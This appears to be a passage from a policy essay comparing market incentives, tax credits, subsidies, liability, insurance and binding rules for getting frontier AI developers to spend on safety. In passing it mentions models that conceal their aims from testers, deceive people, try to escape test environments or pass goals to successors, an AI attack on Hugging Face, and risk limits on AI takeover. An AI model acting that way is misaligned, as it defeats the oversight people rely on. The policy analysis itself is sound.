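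The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has a similar structure, but the models responsible were unreleased and still in testing, so Huang's advice not to release an unsafe product would not have prevented it. He later said of such cases that AI developers who can't control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). But a developer whose products sell well is under no market pressure to shut down, so Huang's answer depends on the developer's conscience or on a government.

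Some harms are also too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but at most $200 million to the developer, even if the developer is fully liable, because a company can't lose more than it has.

Developers have less reason to fund safety research that rivals can copy. Suppose an alignment method would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $40 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $200 million to them together, but any one that paid for it alone would lose $60 million. If alignment wins customers, as Zuckerberg predicts, a developer could recover its spending by keeping the method secret and charging more for a safer product. But its rivals' models would remain less safe. Market rewards are therefore better at funding safety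 features than at funding discoveries that every developer should use.

### Would fear of an industry-wide disaster be enough?

Defenders of the market can reply that a catastrophe would hurt every AI company. Customers would abandon the technology, governments might ban it, and share prices would collapse even at companies that had done nothing wrong. A developer that caused a catastrophe would therefore lose far more than it spent on its own legal bills.

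This reply is stronger than it may appear. In the earlier invented example, a developer declined a measure that cut the chance of an accident by one in a thousand, because it would cost $80 million, including lost sales, and was worth only $20 million to the developer. Suppose the accident would also wipe out half the value of a $1 trillion industry, of which the developer makes up a fifth. The developer would then lose another $100 billion, and avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of that is worth $100 million. The measure is now worth $120 million and still costs $80 million, so a purely selfish developer would take it.

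The result depends heavily on the developer's size. A company that makes up 2 percent of the same industry is worth $20 billion, so the measure is worth at most $20 million to it. If it faces the same costs, it will not adopt the measure. Fear of a shared disaster therefore restrains small developers least, even though an accident at one could do as much damage as an accident at a large developer.

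A developer also gains less from being careful the more reckless it believes its rivals to be. If the large developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone else will cause the collapse anyway, its own care protects its share of the industry only half the time. The $100 million benefit falls to $50 million, the measure is worth $70 million in total, and the developer declines again. Fear of an industry-wide disaster also doesn't solve the problem of research that rivals can copy, because each company would still prefer someone else to pay for it.

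### Nvidia's gift of compute

Nvidia sells chips across the AI industry, so a collapse would cost it money whichever developer caused it. That gives it some reason to pay for safety research that benefits everyone. On 14 October 2026, it pledged $250 million in computing resources to British research on AI safety and security, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*.

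The gift provides $50 million of compute a year for five years through British cloud companies that work with Nvidia, according to Nvidia's announcement. Most of it will go to the wider British safety and security research community, and the rest will support Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories. The gift could support research that no single developer would pay for, and researchers outside AI companies badly need chips.

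But some of the supported work is only loosely connected to preventing serious harm. One of the laboratories, SOFAIR, explores new designs for open-source AI and more accessible ways to develop it, which could easily count as capability work. The gift also helps Nvidia's business by bringing work to its cloud partners, training researchers on its chips and earning goodwill from a government. Providing the compute may well cost Nvidia less than the gift's $250 million value. None of this makes the research less useful, but it suggests that companies will donate most readily where a gift also helps their sales.

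If an hour on a modern chip costs $3, then $50 million a year would rent about 1,900 chips around the clock. That is far more computing power than the Center for AI Safety's cluster of 80 older chips provides, but only about 0.1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The $50 million is also about 7 percent of Anthropic's yearly spending on safety compute, if the rough estimate of $360 million for the first half of 2026 is right. Nvidia is adding chips for outside researchers, so no frontier developer has to move any of its own compute or staff to safety.

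## The case for public incentives: credits, subsidies, liability and insurance

Advocates of public incentives want government to change what a frontier developer gains or loses by moving its own chips to safety work, which Nvidia's gift doesn't do. They accept much of the case for markets, including the claim that a developer's managers know better than officials which experiments should get a thousand chips next week. But they want government to correct the prices those managers face. It can make safety work cheaper through tax credits or grants, or make harm more expensive through liability or compulsory insurance.

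Advocates also doubt that officials could write good instructions. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, argues that nobody yet knows which steps make an advanced AI system safe, so he doesn't want to rely on government to specify them. He would rather give the companies, which have most of the expertise, a strong financial reason to solve the problem.

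### A tax credit for safety research

In early 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a tax credit for safety research. As Haykel describes it in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the credit would equal 25 percent of a developer's total spending on eight kinds of research: security, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, robustness and fail-safes, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. To qualify, the developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It would also have to maintain a public framework stating what it will do if its models reach dangerous levels of capability. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme.

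The publication condition is meant to spread the benefits by letting rivals use the research the credit helps fund. But a 25 percent credit may be too small to get such research funded. In the earlier hypothetical example, an alignment method cost $100 million and was worth $40 million to each of five developers. The credit would cut the cost to $75 million, which is still more than the method is worth to any one developer. No developer would fund it alone unless the credit reached 60 percent, which would bring the cost down to $40 million.

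The credit could also be worth much less than its headline rate. Haykel imagines a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and earns a $10 million credit. A tax credit normally reduces the tax bill by its full amount, but this developer uses the credit to exempt $10 million of income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that saves only $2.1 million, about 5 percent of the research cost. Haykel gives the exemption as one possible method, so Congress could have chosen the more generous one.

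A company without profits has no income tax for a credit to reduce, and Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays it to such companies in cash, or letting them sell it to someone who owes tax. Otherwise the credit would favour a developer with a profitable parent, such as Google DeepMind, for reasons unrelated to safety.

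ARI included the condition about the previous year's spending so that the credit would pay for new research. The condition has little effect on a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer doubles its research budget from $5 billion to $10 billion and cuts safety's share from 8 percent to 5 percent. Its safety spending still rises from $400 million to $500 million, so it qualifies. If the rate applies to all its safety spending, as it seems to in Haykel's example, the developer collects $125 million despite cutting safety's share of the budget.

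Paying only for the increase over last year would cost less, but extra spending this year would raise the base for next year. *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (Hall and van Reenen, 1999) describes this problem in older research credits. At a 25 percent rate, an additional dollar would earn 25 cents now and lose 25 cents a year later, so the developer would gain almost nothing by spending it. Fixing the base at one year's spending would avoid this, but Anthropic's compute spending has grown about ninetyfold since 2023, so any fixed amount would soon be trivial. A better base might be a percentage of the developer's research budget, with the credit paying only for safety spending above it. The tax authority would then need reliable figures for both the research budget and safety spending.

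Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted Republicans to put the credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. In March, Axios reported that lawmakers would probably find financial incentives easier to accept because Republicans had almost no appetite for new AI rules. By the summer, the fight over AI in the bill was about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. ARI helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups against the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Inside Privacy. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July, apparently without the credit. This attempt provides no evidence that incentives are easier to pass than rules, though they may well be.

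### What a subsidy would cost

The following example is illustrative. A developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $500 million, or 5 percent, on safety. Government pays a fraction *s* of the cost of safety work, and the total research budget, including the subsidy, stays at $10 billion. Safety spending then becomes

$500 million / (1 − *s*)^ε

where ε is the elasticity, which measures how strongly the developer responds to the price. If ε is 1, safety spending rises in inverse proportion to its cost, so halving the cost doubles the spending. If ε is 2, halving the cost quadruples it.

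With an elasticity of 1, a 25 percent credit raises safety spending to $667 million, or 6.7 percent of the research budget. Some supporters of binding rules want a third of the research budget to go to safety. To reach that share through subsidies alone, the government would have to pay 85 percent of the cost of safety work, or about $2.8 billion a year for this one developer.

| Elasticity | Safety share of research budget with a 25% credit | Subsidy rate needed to reach one third | Public cost per year at one third |
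|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 85% | $2.8 billion |
| 1.6 | 7.9% | 69% | $2.3 billion |
| 2 | 8.9% | 61% | $2.0 billion |
| 2.6 | 10.6% | 52% | $1.7 billion |

With an elasticity of 1, the developer's own contribution stays at $500 million whatever the subsidy, and taxpayers fund all of the increase. Chips and engineers would still move to safety, because the developer can't get many more of either at short notice. With an elasticity of 2, the developer would raise its own contribution to about $1.3 billion to reach one third.

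The cost would be large by the standards of research policy. Britain's tax relief for business research cost £1.4 billion in 2013, or about $2.2 billion at that year's exchange rate. If the elasticity were 1, raising the share for safety work to one third at a single developer would cost more than that, and there are several developers.

### How companies respond to research credits

The elasticities in the table come from studies of ordinary business research. Hall and van Reenen reviewed evidence from the United States and several other countries and concluded that a dollar of tax credit produces about a dollar of extra research, or an elasticity of about 1. Early American studies had found a weaker response, partly because companies took time to adjust to the credit that Congress introduced in 1981. Guceri and Liu (2017) later used British corporation tax records and a change in the law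 to estimate an elasticity of about 1.6.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from a 2008 British reform that doubled the size limit for a more generous tax relief for small and medium-sized companies, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. The two groups were otherwise similar, so any gap that opened after the reform was probably due to the relief. Research spending more than doubled at the companies below the limit, and their patenting rose by about 60 percent. The researchers calculated that the British scheme produced about $2 of research for each $1 of public money.

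In a 2016 draft, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues put the elasticity at about 2.6. The 2020 version ruled out values below 1.1 with 95 percent confidence. In the version published in 2023, they traced the large effects to companies short of cash.

That explanation suggests a tax credit would have less effect on a frontier developer. A company with €80 million in assets may have a promising project that no bank will finance, so a credit can decide whether the project happens. A developer that can commit more than $100 billion to chips can already fund a $20 million alignment project. It is short of spare chips and engineers, which a credit doesn't create. Part of the subsidy might just raise researchers' pay.

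The studies also measure research that companies hoped to profit from. A credit makes such a project cheaper, and the company keeps the results. Safety work can also delay a product and let a rival get ahead. In an earlier hypothetical example, a developer refused a fully subsidised safety measure because of the sales it would lose.

On the other hand, a frontier developer may be able to respond unusually easily. A British manufacturer that wanted to do more research had to hire and equip people, whereas an engineer at a frontier developer can switch from a capability experiment to a safety experiment within days, using the same chips. The elasticity could therefore be above the range in the studies, although part of any measured response might be ordinary product work relabelled as safety work.

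These estimates are much less reliable for a very large subsidy. The British reform reduced the tax-adjusted cost of research by about a fifth for newly eligible companies, so it offers little guidance on an 85 percent subsidy. Companies may also respond slowly. One Canadian study in Hall and van Reenen's review found a long-run effect almost 20 times the short-run effect. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, according to IFP. If they are right, a credit that takes five years to change research budgets would miss the period when it was most needed.

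An elasticity of 1 seems a reasonable starting assumption for frontier developers, though the true value could be lower. At an elasticity of 1, a 25 percent credit would make a real difference to safety teams but would still leave safety work far below a third of research.

### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Critics object that a credit mostly rewards companies for what they already do. In the illustrative example, the 25 percent credit costs the public $167 million. Of that, $125 million goes to the $500 million of safety work the developer had already planned, and the remaining quarter goes to new work.

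The objection is correct about where the money goes, but the developer also responds to the credit. It keeps spending its own $500 million, so the $125 million it saves on planned work goes into additional safety work, and the country gets $167 million of new research for $167 million of public money. Economists usually judge a research credit by this ratio of new research to public money. Government gets more research from the credit than from direct funding if the ratio is above one, and less if it is below one.

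With a ratio of about one, the choice depends on which projects each method would fund. Hall and van Reenen point out that companies use a credit first for the projects with the highest private returns, whereas government would want to support those with the largest gap between social and private returns. This is a serious weakness in a safety credit. ARI's list includes data privacy, fairness and alignment research. A profit-minded developer would expand its privacy and fairness work first, because customers notice that work and mostly don't notice alignment research. A narrower list would help, but officials would then have to decide which research matters, which the credit was meant to avoid.

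### Grants of money and compute

A grant lets the government choose the project. The government could pay for a study of how models conceal their aims from testers, or lend chips to a university group that can't afford them. Hall and van Reenen accept that a well-chosen grant could in principle do much better than a credit, but they doubt that governments will choose well, because nobody knows in advance which research will succeed and recipients lobby to keep their money. Hall and van Reenen cite work by Cohen and Noll showing that large federal research projects often continued long after their expected costs had exceeded their benefits.

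Grants to a frontier developer can also end up funding other work. Suppose its alignment team uses $300 million of compute a year, and the government lends the team chips worth another $100 million. The developer can move $100 million of its own chips from the team to capability research. The alignment team is then no better off, and taxpayers have in effect paid for capability work. A contract can require the developer to maintain its own contribution, but officials then need to know what it would have contributed without the grant, a difficulty that also weakens ARI's condition.

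Grants to outside researchers largely avoid the problem of public money replacing a recipient's own safety spending, because universities have little safety compute of their own to withdraw. But outsiders often lack access to the newest models, so some important experiments can only happen inside the companies. A government could make its other support for developers conditional on their giving outside researchers access.

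Prizes remove some of the guesswork, because the funder pays only for a result. According to IFP, the ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster methods in a branch of cryptography and produced average speed gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Prizes suit well-defined parts of safety research better than the field as a whole, because judges can measure speed exactly but not whether someone has met an instruction such as "make this model safe".

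### The Institute for Progress plan

Under the plan IFP published in August 2026, incentives would start only when the danger became more serious. Government and industry would agree in advance on thresholds for automated AI research, and the incentives would encourage a developer that crossed one to move compute and talent to safety or to diffusion (wider use of existing AI).

IFP offers several possible thresholds but stresses that they are illustrations. One is a certain rate of improvement from one model to the next. Another is an AI system discovering an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A third is someone using AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with inexpensive commercial equipment, and a fourth is a set amount of harm from models acting against their developers' intentions.

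The plan makes political sense. People who expect automated research to transform AI within two years can agree on a threshold with people who think it never will, because the second group expects the incentives never to start. The plan also costs taxpayers little until the threshold is reached.

But IFP says little about the incentives themselves. Its most concrete suggestion is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, sign contracts with frontier developers. These could include compute subsidies for alignment teams, but IFP doesn't propose an amount or rate. It also asks CAISI to write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and safety, including plans for moving researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. In a shorter account of the plan, Fist and Khan give examples of where those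 resources could usefully go, such as using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software, but they don't specify the incentives either.

The size of the incentive matters a great deal because the plan asks developers to leave automated research just when it becomes most valuable. The first developer to cross the threshold may be months from a decisive lead, and a subsidy that would persuade it to move chips in an ordinary year could easily fail then. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, which is about 3 percent of the $2.8 billion subsidy in the illustrative example.

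Serving customers brings in revenue, while alignment research mostly doesn't, so the incentive would have to pay more for safety than for diffusion for safety work to grow. The government would also need to know how companies used their chips, but IFP doesn't recommend legally requiring them to publish how they divide their compute.

### Liability for harm that a company cannot pay for

Subsidies cover part of what developers spend on precautions, while liability makes carelessness more expensive. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the main advantage of liability is that it directly addresses the core problem of developers creating risks for other people. He was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until government introduces proper regulation.

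Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That could be hard, because few people know what reasonable care with a frontier model would be. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for the injury even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives near other people's homes or keeping a tiger.

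Even strict liability fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of that kind, the worst of which might leave no courts to award damages. He therefore wants courts to act when an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse. The developer would pay compensation for the actual harm plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

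To make the developer face the whole risk, the punitive damages in each case should be roughly

expected uncompensable harm / expected number of smaller accidents

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that carries two risks: a 0.01 percent chance that it kills a million people, and a 0.0001 percent chance that it wipes out humanity. The first risk is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. The second is 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, counting only people alive today. If one smaller accident were certain to follow the system's release, the court should add $81 billion in punitive damages to the compensation. If the chance of such an accident were only one in ten, the punitive damages would have to be $810 billion to keep the developer's expected payment the same. Few developers could pay that, so punitive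 damages can recreate the original problem of liability that exceeds what a developer can pay.

The award also depends heavily on the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. An expert who put it at one in 100 million would reduce the $80 billion to $800 million, and juries would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ this widely. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as their errors don't consistently favor one side, because a developer responds to the average award it expects to pay. That is a fair answer for a risk that comes up in many trials, but if only two or three cases ever reach a jury, a developer could reasonably treat the result as luck.

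Existing American law would not allow most of this. Courts can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, because the failure did limited damage but could have gone much further. Under current law, a court would probably award an amount closer to the actual loss than to the risk.

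### Courts that act after the harm

Weil argues that liability can help prevent irreversible disasters, even though lawsuits come after an injury, because the threat of being sued influences developers beforehand. He wants a developer with doubts about a new system to wait six months for better interpretability tools, because it expects to pay if things go wrong. Drivers slow down partly for the same reason.

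This deterrent depends on small accidents coming before large ones. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, there will have been no near miss to bring to court. It also depends on developers believing the risk estimates. A chief executive who thinks AI cannot cause extinction will expect juries to agree and will set aside little for punitive damages.

Developers could also prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. A company might, for example, train a model never to send a suspicious email without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. The company would then face fewer lawsuits, but everyone else would lose the warning that such accidents provide about the larger risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that this danger is real. He proposes the heaviest damages for accidents that a company could best prevent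 by also reducing the catastrophic risk. To identify those accidents, courts would need a good understanding of how models fail.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer charges its premium every year, before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer must hold a $10 billion policy and faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. To cover expected losses, the premium must average at least $100 million a year. If better monitoring halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the developer saves $50 million a year, which its managers can compare with the cost of the chips used for monitoring. The duty to insure is a binding rule, but the developer chooses how to lower its premium.

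Weil's plan includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer's costs would then rise as soon as it built a more dangerous system, which partly answers the complaint that courts act too late.

Insurance can make people more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on how hard the insurer works to counter this. An insurer can make the developer bear part of each loss, inspect its practices, charge more for greater risk, or refuse cover. It can also pay for safety research that reduces future claims. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the paper.

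Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Companies already have market reasons to avoid everyday product failures, so a broad requirement to insure against those would add little. He favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer covering the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would bar developers from setting up insurers that cover only themselves, because they would still be carrying their own risk. He doesn't expect such a mutual to form unless government requires the insurance.

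A mutual could also help fund research that rivals can copy. No developer would buy the $100 million alignment method alone, but it would be worth buying for a mutual that all five own. Each member would pay $20 million and gain $40 million, and none could leave the others to pay its share.

Cover is limited, however. Weil says current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life is enough for about 1,000 deaths. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests raising the limit with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. It also describes a scheme in which the rest of the industry pays whatever a bankrupt developer still owes. This would protect victims better and give developers more reason to worry about a reckless rival. But a developer close to bankruptcy would know that its competitors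 would pay for its worst mistakes.

Insurance and Weil's liability plan also conflict on punitive damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers find a risk easier to cover if the law limits or bars punitive damages. Weil, however, wants to expand them. He would use ordinary compensation and insurance for harms that a company can cover, and punitive damages for the risk above that level. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, the threshold would rise to $100 billion.

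Insurers would still have to decide which precautions merit a lower premium. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums that reward specific safety practices. But it acknowledges that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security controls reduce risk most, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. Those insurers have had many attacks to learn from, while insurers of frontier AI have no catastrophes to study. If they can't tell whether interpretability research makes a catastrophe less likely, they have no basis for a discount, and the developer has no financial reason to give that research more compute.

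## The case for binding rules on resources and results

A government that subsidises safety work can't be sure how much of it the money will buy. The illustrative developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $500 million on safety. If officials think its elasticity is 2 and pay 61 percent of the cost of its safety work, they will expect safety to reach a third of the research budget. If the elasticity is actually 1, safety will reach only 13 percent. Supporters of binding rules would rather fix the amount of safety work by law and let the cost to the developer vary.

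The law could require either a minimum effort or a particular result. An input rule might require a developer to spend a third of its research budget on safety. A result rule forbids a developer to train or release a model until the model passes a test, so the developer has to spend whatever it takes to pass.

### When a rule beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a regulator should set a price and when it should set an amount. His regulator doesn't know exactly what the work will cost a company. If it sets a price, such as a subsidy for each unit of safety work, the company does more when the work turns out cheap and less when it turns out expensive. That saves money, but the amount of safety work varies. If the regulator sets the amount, it gets that amount even when the work is very expensive. Weitzman's formula is

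advantage of a price = (σ² / 2C''²) × (B'' + C'')

σ² is the variance of the company's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit of work), which measures how far off the regulator's guess is likely to be. C'' is how fast that marginal cost rises as the company does more. B'' is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit usually helps less than the one before. A price is better if the result is positive, and a rule if it is negative.

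The formula is a saving minus a loss. If a unit of work costs θ more than the regulator expected, a company facing a price does θ/C'' less of it. This adjustment saves σ²/2C'' on average. But variation in the amount of work lowers the average benefit, because a shortfall does more damage than an equal surplus does good. That loss is σ²/2C''² times the size of B''.

Suppose σ² and C'' are both 1. If B'' is −4, a price saves 0.5 in costs but loses 2 in benefits, so it is worse than a rule by 1.5. If B'' is −0.5, a price still saves 0.5 but loses only 0.25, so it is better by 0.25.

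A sharp danger threshold resembles the example with a B'' of −4. A developer's monitoring might reliably catch models trying to break out of a test environment only once it covers nearly all of their activity. A little more monitoring may then prevent a disaster just below that level but add almost nothing just above it, so a government would be unwise to let the amount of monitoring depend on how the developer responds to a subsidy. A price is better suited to work whose benefits build up gradually, such as making a chatbot's legal advice more accurate.

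But this argument requires the government to know roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold could be anywhere between 5 and 50 percent of research compute, each extra percentage point has about the same chance of crossing it. The expected benefit then rises in nearly a straight line, B'' is close to zero, and a price is better than a rule by 0.5.

*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) provides a stronger argument for rules, which applies when costs and benefits rise together. If a new model is unusually hard to control, safety work on it will probably be both more expensive and more valuable. A developer that responds only to a subsidy would cut back when the work matters most. In the formula, this reduces the advantage of a price by the covariance of marginal cost and marginal benefit, divided by C''. In the example with a B'' of −0.5, a covariance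 of 0.5 turns the advantage of 0.25 into a disadvantage of 0.25. Such a link seems quite likely for frontier AI, even if nobody can locate a threshold.

### A minimum share for safety

The best-known proposal for minimum spending on AI safety is from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In the version *Science* published in May 2024, they call on "major tech companies and public funders" to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this as comparable to funding for AI capabilities.

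This is an appeal rather than a draft law, and it doesn't define the budget or set a penalty. Its broad list of research problems includes interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and building defences against other people's misuse of AI. A developer could therefore spend a third of its budget on these problems but much less than a third on alignment research.

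If the one-third share became law, the illustrative developer would have to raise its safety spending from $500 million to $3.3 billion. The money would come out of its spending on capability work, which would fall from $9.5 billion to $6.7 billion, whereas under a subsidy taxpayers would pay for most of the increase. If the pace of research rises with the square root of its resources, as Gan assumes for compute, capability research would slow to about 84 percent of its former pace. A developer that made this cut alone would fall behind its rivals, but a law would impose the same share on all of them.

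AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimums for compute instead of budgets. The group, which forecasts AI development, published the plan about a week after the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier developers. In the plan's example, a developer must reserve at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability work. Gan's hypothetical developer starts with 50 percent in capability research, so its capability research would slow to √(5/50), or 32 percent of its former pace. AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which raises the figure to 45 percent.

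A minimum for safety alone would let the developer choose what to cut. Adding the minimum for customers forces the cut onto capability research, and Gan's model gives this some support. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability work. However, that figure includes free users as well as research.

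AI Futures Project would start by requiring developers to use a minimum of about 5 percent of their compute for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A developer that used this compute for capability work would then give its discoveries to competitors. Publication could also make the research less useful, because developers might keep their newest methods out of experiments they have to publish.

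A fixed minimum may add little risk even when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, at least if that research doesn't advance capabilities. Gan chooses one fixed division of compute to use across 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten sets where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than with the best fixed division for that set. When safety work does advance capabilities, the difference can reach 5.9 points in the main comparison.

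Timing matters more in most of these cases. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. The best fixed division lowers it to 58 percent, while a schedule that puts more compute into safety early lowers it to 51 percent at the same total cost to customers, because early safety knowledge protects every later model. These probabilities all follow from one assumed scenario, but they are a reason to be wary of a law that permanently fixes a single share.

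### What happened under India's 2 percent law

India has tried an input rule in a different field. Since April 2014, companies above certain size or profit thresholds have had to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit on corporate social responsibility, which includes schools, health care and sanitation. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why.

In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2018) found that the law increased such activity among the companies it covered. Companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, but large companies that had been spending more reduced theirs. One plausible reason is that generous spending set a company apart less once everyone had to spend.

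The increase is encouraging for supporters of input rules, because even a weak legal duty changed spending. The reductions show how a minimum can become a target. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion a year on research, one giving 2 percent to safety and the other 10 percent. A minimum of 4 percent makes the first add $100 million. If the second drops to the minimum, it cuts $300 million, and total safety spending falls by $200 million.

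This is a greater danger for a low minimum than for a high one. Very few developers, if any, spend so much on safety that they could cut back to a minimum of one third. The danger is greater at the 5 percent of compute that AI Futures Project suggests as a starting point. Anthropic estimates that it uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety, which is about 4 percent of all its compute if research takes two thirds of the total. A 5 percent minimum would therefore require little more of Anthropic than it already does, and could give any developer above 5 percent an excuse to cut back.

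A law could forbid developers to cut the share of compute and staff they give to safety work below its past level, but this would penalise those that raised their share early by holding them to a higher minimum. A developer expecting such a law would have reason to keep its share low until the law passed.

India's law also measures what a company spends rather than what the spending achieves. A company can meet the 2 percent requirement by funding a school that teaches children very little. The law does exclude activities in the normal course of a company's business. A safety minimum would need a similar exclusion for work that a developer would have done anyway to sell its product.

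### A test that the developer has to pass

A result rule moves resources to safety work by making delay expensive. Suppose a finished model would earn $20 million a day but can't go on sale until it passes a safety test. If the developer can pass 30 days sooner by moving $200 million of compute and staff to the problem, it gains $600 million in revenue. It will do so even though no law sets how much it must spend. Safety work that might otherwise have delayed the product while rivals pulled ahead may become the quickest way to get it to market.

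How much compute and staff a developer moves to safety work depends on how hard the test is. A developer whose models already pass doesn't have to move anything, and if nobody knows how to pass, the rule becomes a ban on release. Supporters would accept a ban, since the alternative is to release a model that nobody can show to be safe, but it would be a very serious mistake if the standard were badly chosen.

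Bengio and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of tests would be enough. A test can reveal a dangerous capability, but a model that seems to lack the capability may display it in a slightly different setting. They would therefore make the developer prove that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits by preparing a structured safety case, as manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices do. Government would set the limits, employ experts to check the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false.

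They also want governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if worrying capabilities appear. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached agreed milestones and relax if progress slowed. A developer could easily make a safety case for a system with limited abilities. Such a law, like IFP's thresholds, could therefore win support from people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

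AI Futures Project takes the idea further with a legal limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible AI takeover. In the group's example, the limit averages roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which adds up to a combined risk of about 40 percent over 17 months. The group calls this enormously high, but its example assumes a 75 percent risk if development continues at full speed.

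AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk limit would be better than fixed shares of compute. Most of the extra time from fixed shares would come while models were still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A risk limit would also encourage precautions that fixed shares don't cover. For example, if a developer catches a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, the urgent step is to withdraw the model, whatever share of compute goes to safety.

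But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates against a company it disliked. A fixed share leaves less room for such pressure or misuse, though officials still need a way to verify it. A limit on this month's risk also gives developers little reason to fund alignment research that will take years to produce results. An input rule can support that research, so it makes sense that Bengio and colleagues recommend both a spending minimum and a duty to prove safety.

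### What the law requires in late 2026

The closest thing to an input rule for frontier developers is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Measure 8.2, as it appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits a company's management to overseeing the allocation of staff, money, information and compute "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". These risks include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control.

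The measure sets no minimum for any of these resources. They also go to the people responsible for managing the company's risks, so a developer could follow the measure without expanding its alignment research. The code is more specific about testing. Evaluation teams must have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and the code calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Developers must also describe these resources in a report to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least question a small allocation.

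Measure 4.2 is a rule on results. It lets a developer continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the developer has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the binding law behind the code. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, according to the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Measure 8.2 is therefore not a legal duty in itself, but a developer that gave its risk managers almost nothing would still need to convince the European Commission by some other route that it met the Act's requirements. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including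 by recalling them, was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

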